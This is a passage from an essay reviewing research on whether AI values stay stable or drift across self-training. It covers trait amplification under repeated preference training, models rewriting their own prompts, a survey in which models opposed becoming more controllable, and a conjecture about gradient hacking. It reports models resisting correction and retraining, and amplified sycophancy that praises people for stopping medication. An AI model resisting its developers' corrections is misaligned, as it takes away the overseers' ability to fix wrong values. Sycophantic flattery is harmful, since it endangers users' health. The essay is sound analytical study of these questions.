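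- *Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, trains on pairs of answers and makes one more likely relative to the other. The preferred answer came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model. In the main version, each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights.

Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100 in answers to 12 test questions. If $s_0$ is the seeded model's score and $s_j$ is the score after $j$ more cycles, Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified when

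$$\max_{j \ge 4}\,(s_j - s_0) \ge 15$$

The threshold was 15 points because the judge's scores varied by less than that between runs. A trait that starts above 85 can't rise by 15 points, so the count may miss some growth in traits that were already strong.

Twelve of the 270 document runs met the threshold: five with bliss, five with pessimism about NVIDIA and two with misalignment. Supervised fine-tuning also produced some growth, but small changes to the setup often stopped it. The lucky trait grew when the researchers planted it with 24 examples and sampled 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. When they repeated cases of growth from the same seeded model with new random choices, growth recurred in 43 of 170 repeats, compared with only one of 170 when they also retrained the seeded model.

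With more data, traits tended to stay where they were. Bliss lasted for 20 cycles of supervised fine-tuning without growing or fading.

When a trait grew stronger, it usually damaged the model. One lucky model ended up writing little except emojis, and hopeless models repeated apologies. Sycophancy was a worrying exception, because some models with amplified sycophancy still wrote fluently while praising people for stopping their medication or refusing surgery.

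### Why staying put is not attraction

A simple equation separates the three outcomes. Let $x_t$ be how far the trait is from its level in the original model after $t$ cycles, and suppose each cycle multiplies that distance by $m$:

$$x_{t+1} = m\,x_t$$

The trait decays to its original level if $m$ is below 1, grows if $m$ is above 1, and stays wherever it was put if $m$ is exactly 1. Each case in the table starts at 20 points, and a disturbance adds 10 more after the fifth cycle.

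| Multiplier $m$ | Distance after 10 cycles | Distance after 10 cycles, with the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 1.1 | 52 | 68 |

Only the first case has an attractor, which is the original level. When $m$ is 1, the trait stays at 20 until the disturbance and at 30 afterward, because nothing else moves it. Every level is a resting point, and none draws the trait back. Small copying errors would also add up, like the random rounds of fine-tuning in the earlier example.

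The 20 cycles of bliss therefore show that the models copied the trait accurately, which could happen without any attraction. Testing for attraction would require strengthening or weakening the trait partway through and checking whether it returned to its earlier level, as Chang and colleagues did by sorting blood cells. Roe and colleagues find the result reassuring because a harmful trait is unlikely to get worse from one generation to the next. By the same reasoning, though, a model that is honest 90% of the time should produce a successor that is honest about 90% of the time, because nothing in the loop would make it more honest.

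Where traits faded, the original model acted as an attractor, partly because the researchers began each cycle with a fresh copy of it. Any part of the trait that didn't get into the text was therefore lost. This is only weak evidence that a model's original values would return if its weights carried over from one cycle to the next.

Hopelessness came closest to having two attractors. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights originally scored about 2 out of 100. Runs that began with 14, 16 or 20 hopeless examples climbed to 83 or more, while others with similar numbers fell back to the original level. Across the models tested, growth recurred in 20 of 30 repeats that started from the same seeded model, and in none of the 30 for which the researchers retrained the seeded model. The starting state mattered, as it does for a cell near a basin boundary. But the high-scoring runs ended with a model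 stuck in repetition rather than one with stable values.

### Why preference training adds up

Growth was reliable only when preference training continued from the same weights. The loss for one pair of answers helps to explain this:

$$\mathcal L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

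Here $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ is the rejected one. $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the model gave it at the start of the cycle, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from that starting point. The square bracket measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred answer during the cycle. As this value grows, training pushes the model less.

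At the start of the next cycle, the latest model becomes the new reference, so the bracket returns to zero and the push away from the original model returns to full strength. If each cycle moves a trait by 5 points, ten cycles move it by 50, whereas restarting every cycle from the original weights keeps the total shift at about 5.

With at least 80 pairs of answers per cycle, the lucky trait grew in every run of the main experiment that kept training the same model from cycle to cycle. Bliss also grew strongly and misanthropy moderately, but misalignment hardly changed. Many of these models remained coherent, though their sentences became shorter. When each cycle started from the original weights, growth almost disappeared. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and its scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

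Roe and colleagues also trained one model repeatedly on its own documents without resetting it and found no clear growth, so keeping the weights was not enough by itself. The preference pairs gave the training a direction because they always ranked the newer model above the original.

Real users could supply one too, for instance by slightly preferring flattering answers, as a commenter on Harms's plan feared. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting the number of consecutive updates and restarting from the original weights. But they used small datasets and single-turn conversations, so they can't say whether the leading developers' training would behave the same way.

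None of these models could judge its successor. They answered everyday questions, and the next model was trained to imitate the answers. The experiment therefore tests what happens when values pass through text and no one tries to preserve or improve them. It doesn't test the part of Christiano's argument that is supposed to make errors shrink.

### Six models write their own instructions

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) let six models, all released in 2024 or 2025, rewrite only their own system prompts. Each run began with an empty prompt. A model could draft a new prompt, test it by talking to a copy of itself that used it, and then adopt the draft, reject it or declare that it had finished.

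In this experiment, the state is the prompt text. The weights stay fixed and largely determine how the model rewrites that text, so they correspond to the fixed gene wiring in a cell. The experiment therefore parallels development more closely than retraining does.

Stroganov used three sets of instructions. One gave the model no goal, one told it to make itself happier, and one told it to make itself better in whatever sense it chose. Each model had three runs with each set, for a total of 54 runs, and each run was normally limited to 20 rounds. The table counts the runs in which the model declared that it had finished.

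| Model | No goal | Happier | Better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 |

Both Claude models usually stopped within a few rounds and rejected around 70% of their own drafts, while GPT-4o rejected 3.6%. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 rounds, and it still hadn't stopped.

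A model chooses when to stop editing, so a prompt that it leaves alone after one round may not be at an attractor. A prompt can also stay in one region while the model keeps editing it. In the long GPT-4o run, the prompt mostly stayed between 200 and 300 words, although about 30% of its distinct words were new in a typical round. In one of the happiness runs, Gemini gave itself characters, including the Weaver, the Gardener and the Prism, and returned to each every few rounds. An attractor can be a cycle, as in Kauffman's gene networks, but Gemini returned to similar themes, not identical prompts.

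Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs. Helpfulness did not, because GPT-4o expressed it in only four. No model adopted deception, manipulation or the pursuit of power as a value. The shared values were already in the first prompts the models adopted, so the later rounds did not introduce them.

Individual values appeared and disappeared more than this suggests. In 22 of the 54 runs, a later version of the prompt dropped all the words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. Some of these losses happened because the prompt got shorter. One Claude Sonnet run ended with a prompt of just eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

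To look for attractors, Stroganov sorted value words into 14 groups and compared which groups appeared in the final prompts. The overlap between two prompts is the number of groups they share divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 0.587 for two runs of the same model and 0.476 for runs of different models. That is a difference of roughly one group, since two prompts that each use eight groups have an overlap of 0.6 if they share six and 0.45 if they share five. The difference is very unlikely to be chance, because shuffling the model names lowered the average within models to 0.493. GPT-5.1's prompts had an overlap of 0.77 with one another, but Claude Sonnet's had only 0.28.

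Stroganov takes this as evidence of attractors. But all the runs began from the same empty prompt, so they may have ended near one another because they never moved far apart, as in the case $m = 1$. By contrast, the two groups of leukaemia cells that Huang and Eichler studied took different routes before they converged. A comparable test would start some runs from prompts with contrary values, such as a prompt in which winning matters more than truth, and see whether the model restored honesty.

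To check where the values came from, Stroganov asked five of the models directly about their values, without a system prompt. Each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than the other models' answers, though the differences were small, from 0.03 to 0.17 on the same overlap scale. This suggests that, in the loop, the models mostly wrote down values that earlier training had already given them.

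The study measures the prompts' wording, which may have little to do with how the models behave. In a separate check, Stroganov generated answers under successive prompts from the "better" runs and had the same model judge them blind. GPT-4o showed no consistent preference in any of 20 comparisons. GPT-5.1 preferred the older prompt's answer in eight of 18 comparisons and the newer one's in three. GPT-4o's prompts kept their words for honesty through a hundred revisions, but those revisions may have changed its answers too little to be much of a test of its values.

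Each condition had three runs, so one different outcome would change many of the figures. Stroganov also acknowledges that Claude helped with the writing, and Claude models do well in the comparison.

### Which changes would a model accept?

*Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* (2025) addressed the question more directly by asking 22 models from five companies how much they would want to be modified to have more, or less, of each of 173 traits. The models answered on a scale from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 5 ("strongly want"). The paper argues that if good values are an attractor, a model should welcome changes that improve its alignment and oppose changes that damage it.

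The author also gave each trait an alignment score from −2 to 2. For example, honesty scored 2 and deceptiveness −2, with the signs reversed for questions about having less of a trait. The main result for each model is the correlation between these scores and its roughly 1,700 answers.

"Honest" is also a more pleasant word than "deceptive", so a model that merely favored pleasant words would produce a positive correlation. To allow for this, the author used published human ratings of how pleasant words are to calculate the part of the correlation that pleasantness doesn't explain.

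| Model | Correlation with alignment | After allowing for pleasant words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.04 | −0.29 |

Every model opposed becoming more deceptive, harmful or power-seeking. On less clear-cut changes, the models differed widely. Grok 4.1's correlation was indistinguishable from zero, and all the Grok models had negative figures after the adjustment. Grok 4.1 also strongly opposed becoming "more scheming" in one run and strongly wanted it in another.

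The author expected models from different companies to agree if friendliness were an attractor, and concluded from Grok that friendliness is "a training target we're aiming at". A commenter replied that Grok might have been drawn to the same friendly values until its developer deliberately trained it away from them. The author answered that the pull then can't be very strong. The commenter accepted that the pull might be weak, but thought the basin could still be large. The rainforest model showed that strength of pull and basin size are separate properties, and the survey measures neither. It compares where different training runs ended, but doesn't shift any model's values and observe what the model does next.

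Agreement between different companies' models would have been ambiguous too. Most of these companies train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, so similar answers could come from similar training.

The author raises the most serious objection, which is that models learn to give answers people approve of. GPT-4o opposed becoming more manipulative and more sycophantic, yet users widely criticized it for sycophancy. A model's stated opposition to a change may therefore be weak evidence of how it behaves or how easily training could change it. The author proposes a better experiment, which is to ask models whether they oppose a change, fine-tune them towards it, and measure whether those that objected are harder to change. That would test for resistance in the weights, where Ji and colleagues looked for elasticity.

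The survey also found that most models wanted to be more helpful, honest and ethical, with average answers between 3.9 and 5. Their averages for becoming more "controllable", "obedient" or "submissive" ranged from 1.2 to 3.8. The survey counted obedience as aligned and autonomy as misaligned, which many people would dispute. But if these answers reflect lasting preferences, the values that models would protect don't include a willingness to be corrected.

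### When stable values get in the way

*Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* (2026) conjectures that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, became unusually committed to doing good because it often stated good motives during training, and training then reinforced those motives.

Several commenters doubted this. A model in the habit of stating good motives would state them whether it succeeded or failed. Training would strengthen the habit after a success and weaken it after a failure, so these effects should roughly cancel. They wouldn't cancel if the scoring favoured answers that expressed good motives, but then the scoring would explain the result and the model would not have aligned itself. Another commenter pointed out that the Claude 3 models were the first that Anthropic had trained to have a particular character, which could also explain the result. Outsiders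 can't decide between these explanations without the training records.

Even if the conjecture is right, it's debatable whether developers should want such a model. One commenter argued that values held this strongly make a model harder to steer and correct, and that Anthropic may have avoided them in later models for that reason. In the 2024 experiment that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, Claude 3 Opus resisted being trained to comply with harmful requests. Many people would sympathize with that, but a model with slightly wrong values could resist its developers' attempts to correct them in the same way.

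A pull towards existing values works against every change, including developers' corrections. In the earlier example of repeated fine-tuning, such a pull kept the model from reaching the edge of its safe region, 0.4 away. If the model's values were wrong and better ones lay 0.4 away, the same pull would keep the developers from reaching them with rounds of the same size. They would need a much larger change, and Harms came to fear that such a change might knock an agent out of the basin.

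Another commenter replied that a model which cares about doing good has a reason to find out when it is failing, and so should welcome correction. But this helps less if the model's idea of "good" is wrong, as with "human schmourishing". The commenter also accepted that such a model might refuse some corrections, just as a good person wouldn't agree to be brainwashed.

A version of this problem appears in the fruit fly model, where the tissue could correct its widened stripes only after Ingolia's revision made the individual cells less stable.
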